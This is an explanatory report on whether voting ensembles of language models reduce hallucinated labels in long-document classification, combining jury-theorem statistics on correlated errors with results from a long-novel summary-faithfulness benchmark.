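# Do ensembles of language models reduce hallucination when classifying long documents?

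## What is being combined, and what would count as an improvement

Language models can read a document of several hundred pages and classify it, for example by labelling a contract as standard or unusual, a court file as relevant or not, or a summary as accurate or not. They make mistakes, some of which have no basis in the document. One proposed remedy is an ensemble, in which two or more models judge the same document and a rule or a further model combines their answers into one. This could reduce errors if models from different developers make mistakes on different documents, because the others could then outvote the one that is wrong.

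*LongNovel* (2026) tests a typical ensemble. Its benchmark (a fixed set of test items with known answers) is built from Chinese and English fiction. In the longest items, a model receives a summary and about 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a novel, and scores the summary's faithfulness to the story from 0 to 5. A score of 3 or more counts as "faithful". *LongNovel* combines the judgments of DeepSeek-v4-flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-chat and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and labels a summary "unfaithful" if at least two of the three models score it below 3.

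The three models are the members of the ensemble. Each member's label is its verdict, and the ensemble takes a majority vote, choosing the label that at least two members gave. The task, long-context classification, is to give one label from a fixed set to an input of thousands to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The best single member is the model that is most accurate when used alone. At 100,000 tokens that was DeepSeek-v4-flash, and the majority vote was not more accurate.

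### Why length causes errors

The evidence for a label is usually in one place in a short text but is often spread across a novel. In one LongNovel item, a nameless narrator kneels at his master's grave for three thousand years, and a man called Su Qin first appears in a later chapter. The summary wrongly attributes the kneeling to Su Qin. No single passage exposes the mistake, so a model has to keep track of who the narrator is across chapters.

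Models also miss or misread passages. In another item, from a historical novel, the emperor leads 40,000 troops against a rebellion while 70,000 men have left with another general for a different war. In the summary, the 70,000 march against the rebels. DeepSeek's model gave that summary 5 out of 5 and wrote that it contained no hallucinations. Errors like these have different causes, which a wrong label alone does not identify. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about very long documents, therefore records the supporting pages and a rule for checking each answer. Researchers can use these to tell whether a model never found the right page, used the wrong evidence, or ignored a condition in the question.

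Models sometimes lose track of the instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, returned no valid score for any LongNovel item of 64,000 tokens or more. It repeated itself or summarized the novel instead. Larger models occasionally do this too. When asked to score one 100,000-token crime novel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plot synopsis instead.

The loss can be large. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models looked for errors in financial documents. Their F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms, was about 58 to 60% on short research reports and under 10% on bond prospectuses. But prospectuses differ from research reports in more than length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) isolated it by taking short problems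 and inserting irrelevant text between the facts at the start and the question at the end. In a separate test, the models had to recite the facts and the question word for word. Llama-3.1-8B could do so for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems stretched to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%. Using blank spaces as filler also lowered accuracy. These are older models, and the effect varied even among them. With blank filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks.

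Longer documents are not always harder to classify. When the label depends only on the general subject, the opening of a text may be enough. In *Beyond Token Limits* (2025), cutting texts to 512 tokens made no significant difference to how well Longformer, a model designed for long inputs, assigned topics. DeepSeek-v4-flash also did at least as well on LongNovel's longest items as on its shortest. A long document is therefore a hard test of an ensemble only if the evidence is also spread far apart or located somewhere easy to miss.

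### Three faults that share the name hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for three different faults in a classifier, and an ensemble may cure one of them without touching the others.

The simplest kind of hallucination is a label outside the allowed set. *Majority Rules* (Kamen and Kamen, 2025) uses the word this way for models that sort texts into a fixed list of categories, and counts misclassification as a separate weakness. A program can catch this fault without reading the document, by checking the label against the list. Badly formed answers are a similar fault. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) asked for a label only, but some open models added explanations in as many as 10% of cases, which were scored as errors. A vote removes most faults of this kind, since two members of an ensemble are unlikely to invent the same category, but so does checking the answer and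 trying again if it fails.

The second fault is a label that the document does not support. *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Halder and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual definition, that a response hallucinates if and only if it contradicts the document or introduces information with no grounding in it. The paper applies this definition to summaries of book chapters, but it fits verdicts equally well. In a task like LongNovel's, both the summary and the model that judges it may hallucinate. For example, GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model, rejected a faithful summary of *Tess of the d'Urbervilles* and listed corrections, one of which replaced "striking Alec with her glove" with the same words.

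A model can also give the right label for an invented reason. If a model had marked the summary with the 70,000 troops "unfaithful" because of some other error that was not there, an accuracy score would still count the label as correct. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) addresses this in scientific fact-checking. Every claim in its data is false or misleading, so the right verdict is always "Incorrect", and it separately assesses whether the model's reasoning rests on the cited study and is enough to justify the verdict. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) has models mark the passages that make a document relevant, and treats text that does not occur in the document as paraphrase or possible hallucination. A vote over labels cannot detect invented reasons, because three members can agree on "unfaithful" for three different ones.

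From here on, a hallucinated verdict means the second or third fault, in which the label, or the reason given for it, is unsupported or contradicted by the document.

Inconsistency means that a model gives the same input different labels on repeated runs. *LLM4Trust* (2026) measures it as the share of items on which five runs do not all return the same output. Lowering the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, reduces inconsistency but may not remove it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) twice reran a judging model at temperature zero, and the model repeated its earlier outcome labels on 96.7% and 93.3% of items. A perfectly consistent model can still be useless, as when GLM-4-9B labelled every summary "faithful" on repeated runs of LongNovel's 64,000-token items.

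### Ways to combine the verdicts

Different rules for combining the same verdicts can produce opposite labels. Suppose three members of an ensemble judge a summary that contains an error. Two call it "faithful", with 55% and 60% confidence, and the third calls it "unfaithful" with 95% confidence. On past documents, the first two were each right 70% of the time and the third 90%.

- A majority vote returns the label that most members gave, here "faithful". With more than two labels there may be no majority. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, therefore distinguish a majority rule, under which a five-member ensemble abstains unless three members agree, from a plurality rule, under which the most common answer wins.
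- A weighted vote gives more say to members with a better record. If a member is right with probability *p*, the best weight is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives for members that err independently. The two weaker members get about 0.85 each and the stronger one 2.20, so the stronger one wins and the label is "unfaithful".
- Averaging probabilities uses each member's confidence as well as its choice. The average probability of "faithful" is (0.55 + 0.60 + 0.05)/3 = 0.40, so the label is again "unfaithful". *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) combines a weighted form of this average with an estimate of each member's reliability, while *Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) takes a majority vote of three models and averages only when all three disagree.
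- A veto rule lets a set minority decide. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), four rejections out of fourteen are enough to mark an output invalid, a rule meant for members that approve too readily. Unanimity is the extreme case: in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) a committee passes a database query only if every member does, so each extra member is another chance to block it. With three members, unanimity would reject the summary.
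- In a layered pipeline, later models read the verdicts of earlier ones before giving their own. LongNovel's researchers used one to label their data: GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored a summary and explained the score, and Gemini 3 Flash, from Google, read both assessments and decided. The outcome in the example would depend on whether the last model found the third member's reasons convincing.
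- A cascade saves money by starting with a small model and calling a larger one only if the first answer looks doubtful. If the 55% member came first and the system accepted its answer, the member that noticed the error would never see the document.

All six rules act on complete answers. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also treats two other kinds of system as ensembles: those that pick one model in advance for each query, and those that merge several models' output while the models are still generating it. It classes systems in which models have distinct roles and exchange answers as "collaboration", which would cover many layered pipelines. This distinction matters when comparing studies, because a model that has been given another's verdict no longer gives an independent one.

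Self-voting samples one model several times on the same input and takes the majority answer. This reduces inconsistency, but it improves accuracy only if the model is right more often than not. As the number of runs grows, the majority approaches certain success if the model labels a given document correctly six times out of ten, and certain failure if it does so only four times out of ten. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) argues for mixing models because of this limit. When one model repeats the same hallucination, the wrong answer wins the vote, and only a differently trained model has much chance of contradicting it. Self-voting is more practical in one respect, because a single model's confidence scores are all on one scale and those of different models may not be. This is one reason *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse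 LVLM ensembles?* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, rates single-model ensembles among the easiest to work with.

### What the ensemble has to beat

Whether an ensemble seems worth its cost depends on which of its members it is compared with. Till and colleagues report three comparisons on the same set of reasoning and knowledge questions, which are much shorter than a novel. Across 586 ensembles of strong, evenly matched models, voting raised accuracy by an average of 9.67% over the worst member, 3.70% over the median member and 1.33% over the best.

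Those were favourable conditions. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible three-member juries drawn from its five best judging models, and the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025), no voting ensemble surpassed the best single model at classifying hallucinations by type. Tieman and Markou instead compared ensembles with one another. When they chose five-model ensembles for how differently the members produce their answers, majority voting gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than in other ensembles of similar capability. This is evidence about which models to combine, but it cannot show whether the vote beats the best individual member.

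An ensemble can easily beat the average score of its members, because that average includes models nobody would choose to use alone. The real test is whether it beats the best single member, which is what a sensible user would otherwise run. Till and colleagues point out that this test assumes the user knows which member is best, and often the user does not. A user with a few hundred labelled documents can find out by testing each member, but one who cannot label any may reasonably value an ensemble as insurance against a bad choice. If a study picks the best member using the same questions it reports results on, luck inflates the winner's score. Choosing on separate questions avoids this.

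Comparisons also need to account for cost. Three members reading a 100,000-token novel process 300,000 tokens in total, and the same money could pay for three readings by the best member. If a study compares three calls with one, any gain could come from mixing models or from reading the document more often. Till and colleagues allow 40 samples per question on each side. An ensemble divides them among its members, while each single model it is compared with votes over 40 of its own answers. This removes the advantage of extra attempts, though spending can still differ somewhat because models have different prices.

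Plain accuracy can be a misleading score for these comparisons when one label is much more common than the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of each class that a model labels correctly. Suppose 90 of 100 summaries are faithful and 10 are not. A model that answers "faithful" every time is right on 90 of them, but its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, the same as random guessing. A second model correctly labels 72 of the 90 faithful summaries and 7 of the 10 unfaithful ones. It is right on 79, and its balanced accuracy is (80% + 70%)/2 = 75%. The first model is therefore the best single member by accuracy, but the second is best by balanced accuracy. An ensemble that matched the first model's 90% accuracy might still miss every unfaithful summary. LongNovel's test set is half faithful and half unfaithful, so the two measures are equal there.

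## What theory says a vote can gain, and how shared errors limit it

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet asked how likely a majority of jurors is to reach the correct verdict if each juror is right with a known probability. His answer explains why an ensemble might beat its best single member, but it rests on two conditions that ensembles of language models usually fail to meet.

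### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem applies to a choice between two labels, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions for it, competence and independence. Competence means that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, with *p* above 1/2. Independence means that learning whether one voter is right does not change the probability that another is. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is correct rises toward 1 as the (odd) number of voters grows.

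Suppose three members each label 70% of documents correctly and err independently. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78% of the time. With five such members the majority is right 84% of the time, and with nine it is right 90% of the time.

Voting improves accuracy when added members correct more answers than they spoil. When two members join a single one, they correct its answer if it is wrong and both of them are right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.147. They spoil its answer if it is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.063. The difference of 8.4 points is the rise from 70% to 78.4%. If *p* is below 1/2, added members spoil more answers than they correct, so every added pair makes the majority vote less accurate.

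### Unequal members can lower accuracy

Real ensembles rarely have equally accurate members, and then independence is not enough. Suppose the best member is right on 85% of documents and two others on 65% each, and all three err independently. The majority is right in three cases:

- all three members are right (0.85 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 35.9%)
- the best member and just one of the others are right (0.85 × 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 38.7%)
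- the best member is wrong and both others are right (0.15 × 0.65 × 0.65 = 6.3%)

These add up to about 81%, four points below the best member alone. The two weaker members correct the best one on 6.3% of documents but outvote it when it is right on 10.4%. The vote would beat the best member only if each weaker member were right more than 70.4% of the time. In general, a vote that adds two members with equal accuracy *q* to a best member with accuracy *p* beats that member only if *q*/(1 − *q*) is greater than the square root of *p*/(1 − *p*).

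A weighted vote avoids the loss. With the log-odds weights described earlier, the best member gets 1.73 and the other two get 0.62 each. Their combined weight of 1.24 is too small to outvote the best member, so the ensemble always returns its label. The user pays for three readings but gains no accuracy over using the best member alone. Adding a fourth member, also at 65%, would let the three weaker ones win when they all agree, but this raises accuracy only to 85.5%. Setting the weights also usually requires a set of labelled documents.

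*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that if errors are independent and the best possible rule combines the votes, the best ensemble of a given size consists of the most accurate models available. Choosing a weaker model over a stronger one therefore makes sense only when the stronger model's errors overlap too much with those of the members already chosen.

### Models that never communicate can still err together

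Models' votes can be dependent even when no model sees another's verdict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, anything that influences several votes at once will correlate them. For human jurors, these common causes include the witnesses they all heard and the language and concepts they all use. The models in an ensemble share the document, usually the prompt, and often much of their training data.

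Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, adapted Condorcet's result to jurors who share the same evidence. In their model, jurors' votes are independent once the evidence is fixed, but the evidence may be misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If ten jurors have acquitted a guilty defendant, the evidence is probably misleading, so the eleventh juror will probably acquit too. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1.

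For example, suppose the evidence points the right way in 90% of cases, and each juror has an 80% chance of interpreting it as an ideal observer would. One juror is then right in 74% of cases, a majority of three in 82%, and a majority of nine in 88%. No jury, however large, gets above 90%, because adding jurors averages out their misreadings of the evidence but cannot correct evidence that points the wrong way.

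How well this fits a long document depends on the label. A court file can point to the wrong person, so even a perfect reader of it may reach the wrong verdict. But if the label is whether a summary matches a novel's plot, the correct answer depends only on the text. Dietrich and List also assume that jurors interpret every possible body of evidence better than chance, and that assumption can fail for a long document. The novel with the nameless narrator is a plausible case, since most models might attribute his actions to the wrong man.

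The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes this as a tension between Condorcet's two conditions. Votes look independent only after we hold fixed everything the voters have in common, including the document. But voters may usually get that document wrong, and then a very large vote almost always returns the wrong label, as with self-voting.

Adding members can therefore reduce accuracy even when the average member is good. Suppose members are right 95% of the time on seven documents out of ten, and 45% of the time on the other three. One member's overall accuracy is 80%. A vote of three raises this to 82%, but accuracy falls to 81% with nine members and 79% with twenty-five, because larger votes are wrong more often on the hard documents. As more members are added, accuracy approaches 70%.

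Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a more encouraging theorem, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. It requires a weaker kind of competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, competence must be 0.55 at least as often as it is 0.45, 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, and so on. The example above violates this premise because it has many documents at 45% and none at 55%. Whether real documents satisfy it is an empirical question that cannot be settled from average accuracy.

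### How many votes an ensemble is really worth

The usual measure of dependence is the error correlation, *r*. For two members, it is the correlation between their lists of results, with 1 for each document a member gets wrong and 0 for each one it gets right. An *r* of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and an *r* of 1 means the members get exactly the same documents wrong.

Now take *N* members that all have accuracy *p*, with the same correlation *r* between every two of them. The mean vote is the share of members that are right about a given document. Its variance, which measures how much that share swings from one document to the next, comes from adding up *N* variances of *p*(1 − *p*) and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *rp*(1 − *p*), and dividing by *N*²:

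variance of the mean vote = *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*

If *r* is 0, the variance shrinks towards 0 as members join. The share of members that are right then settles at *p*, which is above one half, and Condorcet's result follows. If *r* is positive, the variance never falls below *rp*(1 − *p*), so the share still varies between documents however many members there are. A very large vote is still always right if the share only varies between 60% and 80%, but if the share falls below one half on some documents, the majority is wrong about those. With nine members at 70% accuracy, the share's standard deviation is 0.15 if they are independent and 0.31 if *r* is 0.391, compared with 0.46 for one member.

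The effective number of votes is the number of independent voters whose mean vote would have the same variance:

effective number of votes = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula from survey statistics to nine language models labelling short pairs of sentences. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. As *N* grows, the number of independent votes approaches 1/*r*, which is about 2.6 here. With the same correlation, five models would be equivalent to 1.95 votes and a hundred to 2.52.

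Each new member removes much less variance than the one before. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, finds that growing an ensemble from *k* to *k* + 1 members reduces variance in proportion to (1 − *r*)/(*k*(*k* + 1)). The ninth member therefore removes only 1/36 as much variance as the second, but costs just as much to run on a 100,000-token document if the two have the same price.

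The formula assumes that every pair of members is equally correlated, which is never quite true. A second method that drops this assumption gave Kohli 2.16 instead of 2.18. A more serious limitation is that the effective number measures how noisy the average is, not how the average compares with the best member. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, 21 judging configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel was more accurate than any of them alone. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to nearly as many, but their vote beat the best judge on the same items by only 0.2 points.

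The effective number of judges also affects how much confidence a unanimous vote deserves. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) calculates that ten judges that all agree provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, so a user who treats a ten-out-of-ten vote as near-certain is counting some of the same information more than once.

### The error that remains in an infinitely large vote

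The variance alone does not settle whether a very large vote still makes errors, or how many. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* derives a figure from a one-factor Gaussian model, in which a single hidden quantity accounts for everything the members' errors have in common. The model works as follows:

1. Each member *j* has a hidden score on each document, *Z*ⱼ = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) *ξ*ⱼ. *U* is the same for all members and represents how easy the document is. *ξ*ⱼ is the member's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and ρ is the correlation between two members' scores.
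2. A member is wrong when its score falls below a threshold. To give every member the error rate *e*, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(*e*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function.
3. For any one document *U* is fixed, and the members' errors are then independent. An infinitely large majority is wrong exactly when each member's chance of error on that document is above one half.
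4. That happens when *U* is below Φ⁻¹(*e*)/√ρ. The probability of such a document is the error of the infinite vote:

limiting error = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*)/√ρ)

With an error rate of 30% and ρ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.30) is −0.524. Dividing by √0.5 gives −0.742, and Φ(−0.742) is about 0.23. An unlimited number of models thus reduces the error from 30% only to 23%. Accurate members gain more in proportion, as the formula's results for two error rates show:

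| Correlation of hidden scores (ρ) | Limiting error if each member errs on 30% | Limiting error if each member errs on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.9% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 22.9% | 3.5% |
| 0.80 | 27.9% | 7.6% |

In this model, a majority vote is the best possible way to combine the members' votes, because the members are interchangeable and their errors do not depend on the true label.

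The ρ in this formula is a latent correlation, meaning a correlation between hidden scores. It is usually larger than *r*, the correlation between the 0/1 errors, because reducing a score to "right" or "wrong" discards information. At an error rate of 30%, a latent correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of only about 0.32. Researchers estimate ρ by finding the value at which the statistical model reproduces how often two members are wrong together.

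Using the correlation between 0/1 errors (*r*) in place of the correlation between latent scores (ρ) makes a vote look better than it is. For members with a 30% error rate, an *r* of 0.391 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.60 and a limiting error of about 25%. Putting 0.391 into the formula as ρ would give 20%. For 67 models on mathematics problems, Chen reports an average correlation of 0.53 between 0/1 errors and 0.78 between latent scores, and acknowledges using the wrong one in an earlier version of the analysis.

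### When two members accept the same false claim

Some systems use only two models. One checks the other's verdict, and a person reviews any disagreement. If both models accept the same false claim, which is called false agreement, the system does not flag the error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) expresses the frequency of false agreement in terms of the two models' error rates and the correlation between their errors.

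Consider only false claims, such as unfaithful summaries. Let *E*₁ be 1 when the first member accepts one and 0 when it rejects it, let *E*₂ be the same for the second member, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares they accept. Both are wrong when *E*₁*E*₂ = 1, so the rate of false agreement is the average of that product. By the definition of covariance, this average is *p*₁*p*₂ plus the covariance of *E*₁ and *E*₂, and the covariance is *r* times the two standard deviations:

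false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose the two members wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of them. With *r* = 0.3, the second term adds 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218, or about 2 points, bringing the total to about 2.5%. The total cannot exceed 5%, because the two cannot err together more often than the better one errs. Disagreement would expose 90% of the better member's errors if errors are independent, about half at *r* = 0.3, and none at the 5% maximum.

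The formula also shows why pairing a model with a less correlated one doesn't always reduce false agreement. Suppose we replace the 5% member with one that wrongly accepts 15% of false claims but has a correlation of only 0.1 with the 10% member. False agreement is then 1.5% + 1.1% = 2.6%, slightly more than before, because the higher error rate outweighs the two-thirds drop in correlation.

The formula requires documents with known labels. Gorbett and colleagues also found a lower bound on shared errors that doesn't require labels. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. In their worked example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept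 the true one. The method can prove those 6 shared errors, but the other 4 look the same as agreement on the true statement. It therefore misses most shared errors when models are wrong but consistent.

### A ceiling that no vote can exceed

In larger ensembles, the co-failure rate is the share of documents that every member gets wrong. Chen proves that any rule that picks one of the members' answers has an accuracy of at most 1 minus this rate, because when every member is wrong, the rule must pick a wrong answer.

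This ceiling applies to majority votes, weighted votes, cascades and systems that choose one model per document, but not to a layered pipeline in which the last model can reread the document and give its own answer. Averaging probabilities can also exceed the ceiling, but only if there are three or more labels. Suppose the right label is B, one member gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Both members choose wrongly, but the averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the ensemble returns B.

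A selection rule can therefore beat the best single member by at most the share of documents that member gets wrong, minus the co-failure rate. In the earlier example of independent members at 85%, 65% and 65%, all three are wrong on 0.15 × 0.35 × 0.35 = 1.8% of documents. The accuracy ceiling is 98%, compared with 81% for the majority vote. Reaching it would take a rule that picks a correct member on every document where at least one is correct. A low ceiling proves that an ensemble is not worth building, but a high one leaves the question open.

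Before building an ensemble, a user can estimate the maximum accuracy of a vote by running the candidate models on labelled documents and counting how often all of them fail. Chen found that all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Even if the true rate were 3.0%, no vote among those models could exceed 97% accuracy.

Researchers report pairwise correlations more often than the co-failure rate, but the co-failure rate can be calculated from them only when the ensemble has two members. In that case, it is the false-agreement formula applied to all documents. Chen proves that the calculation is impossible for three or more members, using members that are wrong half the time, and the same construction works for more accurate members. In both columns below, three members label 100 documents. Each member is right on 70, and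 any two members are wrong together on 15, which makes *r* about 0.29 for every pair.

| | Errors come in pairs | Errors come alone or all together |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with no member wrong | 55 | 40 |
| Documents with one member wrong | 0 | 45 |
| Documents with two members wrong | 45 | 0 |
| Documents with all three wrong | 0 | 15 |
| Ceiling for any selection rule | 100% | 85% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 55% | 85% |

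The two columns match on every statistic based on single members or pairs. Yet the vote is 15 points worse than a single member in the column with the higher ceiling, and 15 points better in the other.

When errors come in pairs, the lone dissenter is always right. A rule that had learned this from labelled documents would choose the dissenter's label and score 100%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* shows more generally that correlated errors can help a combining rule if they follow a pattern it can learn. The paper's rule records which label was usually correct for each combination of votes. This requires a lot of labelled data, because 13 members can vote in 8,192 combinations, many of which will rarely occur in the sample.

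The Gaussian model fills in the missing information by assuming a shape for the errors. Chen considers a different shape, in which every member misclassifies certain documents and errors on the rest are independent. Suppose 5% of documents are misclassified by every member, and each member errs on 20% of the others. Each member's total error rate is then 24%, and *r* is about 0.17. As the ensemble grows, both the co-failure rate and the error of the majority vote approach 5%. Under a Gaussian model with the same error rate and the same *r*, the co-failure rate approaches 0, but the error of the majority vote approaches about 9.5%. The accuracy of the limiting-error formula therefore depends on its assumption about the shape of the errors.

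The evidence for that assumption is mixed. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* reports that the Gaussian model closely reproduced how many of twelve language models failed at once on medical questions. Chen found that it predicted less than half the actual co-failure rate for 67 language models. The two findings are compatible because the discrepancy was absent for pairs and grew with the number of models. The Gaussian figure is probably a fair guide for an ensemble of three or five.

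### What only measurement can settle

None of these formulas gives the correlation *r*, but their results depend heavily on it. Nine equally accurate members are equivalent to five independent votes if *r* is 0.1 and only about one and a half if *r* is 0.6.

The cause of the correlation also matters, because a differently trained model may correct a shared flaw but is less likely to help with a document that is ambiguous to everyone. Documents that are hard for any reader make errors coincide even between models with nothing else in common. To separate this effect from other shared errors, Kohli grouped items by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them, then simulated judges that had the real judges' error patterns within each group but voted independently. If the real panel did worse than the simulated one, difficulty as humans experience it could not explain the gap. On his data,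 such difficulty accounted for only a small part of the real panel's shortfall.

Theory also doesn't settle whether errors become more correlated as documents get longer. If the label depends on one easily missed sentence in a novel, all the models may miss it. But long inputs also cause failures that affect only one model, such as losing track of the instructions and writing a plot synopsis. Those failures would make errors less correlated, and a vote could correct them.

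Comparing *r* across document lengths could be misleading, because *r* depends partly on the error rate. Suppose longer documents raise each member's error rate from 10% to 30% while the latent correlation stays at 0.5. In the Gaussian model, *r* then rises from about 0.25 to about 0.32, even though the members are no more alike than before. To find out whether length makes models err together, a researcher needs each member's label for every document at every length, and has to either estimate the latent correlation or count how often members are wrong on the same document.

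## Direct tests of voting on long inputs

The closest test of voting on long documents is *LongNovel* (August 2026). It tests two ensembles of three models each, comparing each ensemble's vote with its individual members at four text lengths. At the two longest, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens, neither vote beat its best single member. But the test sets at those lengths are small, and models helped to label them, so the result should be read with caution.

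### How the researchers built LongNovel

The texts come from 29 Chinese novels and from BookSum, an older collection of English books with human-written summaries. The researchers employed 16 annotators for the Chinese novels. For each stretch of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, one annotator wrote a summary and two others revised it. The researchers then joined neighbouring stretches into texts of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 100,000 tokens, and used Gemini 3 Pro to condense the matching human summaries to between 900 and 1,500 words. They counted tokens with Qwen3's tokenizer. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the text more finely, so the longest texts average about 140,000 tokens by that count.

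The test set has 200 summaries at 16,000 tokens, 200 at 32,000, 100 at 64,000 and 100 at 100,000. The 600 come from three sources:

- 212 are condensed human summaries, which count as faithful.
- 156 are human summaries that GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote to contain errors, so they count as unfaithful.
- 232 are summaries that GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o wrote from the novels. Nobody planted errors in these, so their labels come from the layered pipeline described earlier.

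The researchers sort errors into eight types: a wrong character or place, a wrong number, a wrong relationship, a statement turned into its opposite, an altered event, events in the wrong order, a false cause, and an invented event. One summary can contain several. In the faithful summary of an item from *Sense and Sensibility*, Fanny Dashwood persuades her husband to give his sisters nothing. In the unfaithful version, she persuades him to provide for them generously, and Robert Ferrars appears in place of Edward Ferrars.

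Two researchers checked 204 of the 600 test summaries against the novels. Their agreement on whether a summary contained a hallucination was 0.902, where 1 is perfect. They agreed least about events in the wrong order (0.820). Their task was easier than the models' because they saw each unfaithful summary next to a faithful one and could look for the difference.

### The newer trio and its best member

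The newer ensemble is the trio introduced earlier. Each model ran at temperature zero and read the novel before the summary. The table gives balanced accuracy. Its last column, calculated for this report and not taken from LongNovel, shows the score a vote would have reached if three models with these accuracies had erred independently.

| Text length (tokens) | DeepSeek-v4-flash | GPT-5.2-chat | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Majority vote | Vote if errors were independent |
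|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.755 | 0.820 | 0.871 |
| 32,000 | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.665 | 0.815 | 0.845 |
| 64,000 | 0.830 | 0.810 | 0.680 | 0.830 | 0.873 |
| 100,000 | 0.830 | 0.740 | 0.670 | 0.820 | 0.843 |

DeepSeek-v4-flash was the best single member of the ensemble at every length, tied with GPT-5.2-chat at 16,000 tokens. The vote got seven more summaries right than DeepSeek-v4-flash at 16,000 tokens, one more at 32,000, the same number at 64,000 and one fewer at 100,000.

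LongNovel used 10,000 random resamples of the summaries to test whether the vote differed significantly from DeepSeek-v4-flash on the two longest sets. The two scored the same at 64,000 tokens (p = 1.000), and the vote scored 0.010 lower at 100,000 (p = 0.827). Neither result is close to significant, but with 100 summaries only a large difference could be. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% confidence interval is 0.740 to 0.890 for the vote and 0.750 to 0.900 for DeepSeek-v4-flash. These data are consistent with a true gain or loss of a few points from voting.

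The best evidence in LongNovel that voting helps is that the vote got seven more summaries right than DeepSeek's model at 16,000 tokens, but this evidence is weak. Its strength depends on how often the two disagreed. If they disagreed on 21 of the 200 summaries and the vote was right on 14 of those, a gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about 19% of the time.

### How far shared errors held the vote back

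The last column of the table gives the probability that at least two of the three models are right, calculated as in the earlier example with unequal members. The calculation assumes that each model is as accurate on faithful summaries as on unfaithful ones. This is not quite true, but using LongNovel's separate figures for the two classes changes each result by less than 0.001.

DeepSeek-v4-flash was right on 485 of the 600 summaries, and the vote was right on 492. If the three models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right on about 515. The vote therefore achieved roughly a quarter of the gain expected from independent errors, most likely because the models often misjudged the same summaries.

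Voting brought no gain over DeepSeek's model on the two longest sets, but for different reasons. At 64,000 tokens, voting would have gained more than four points if the models' errors had been independent, so shared errors could explain the entire shortfall. At 100,000 tokens, it would have gained only 1.3 points even with independent errors, because GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fallen so far behind DeepSeek's model that they would have outvoted it when it was right almost as often as when it was wrong.

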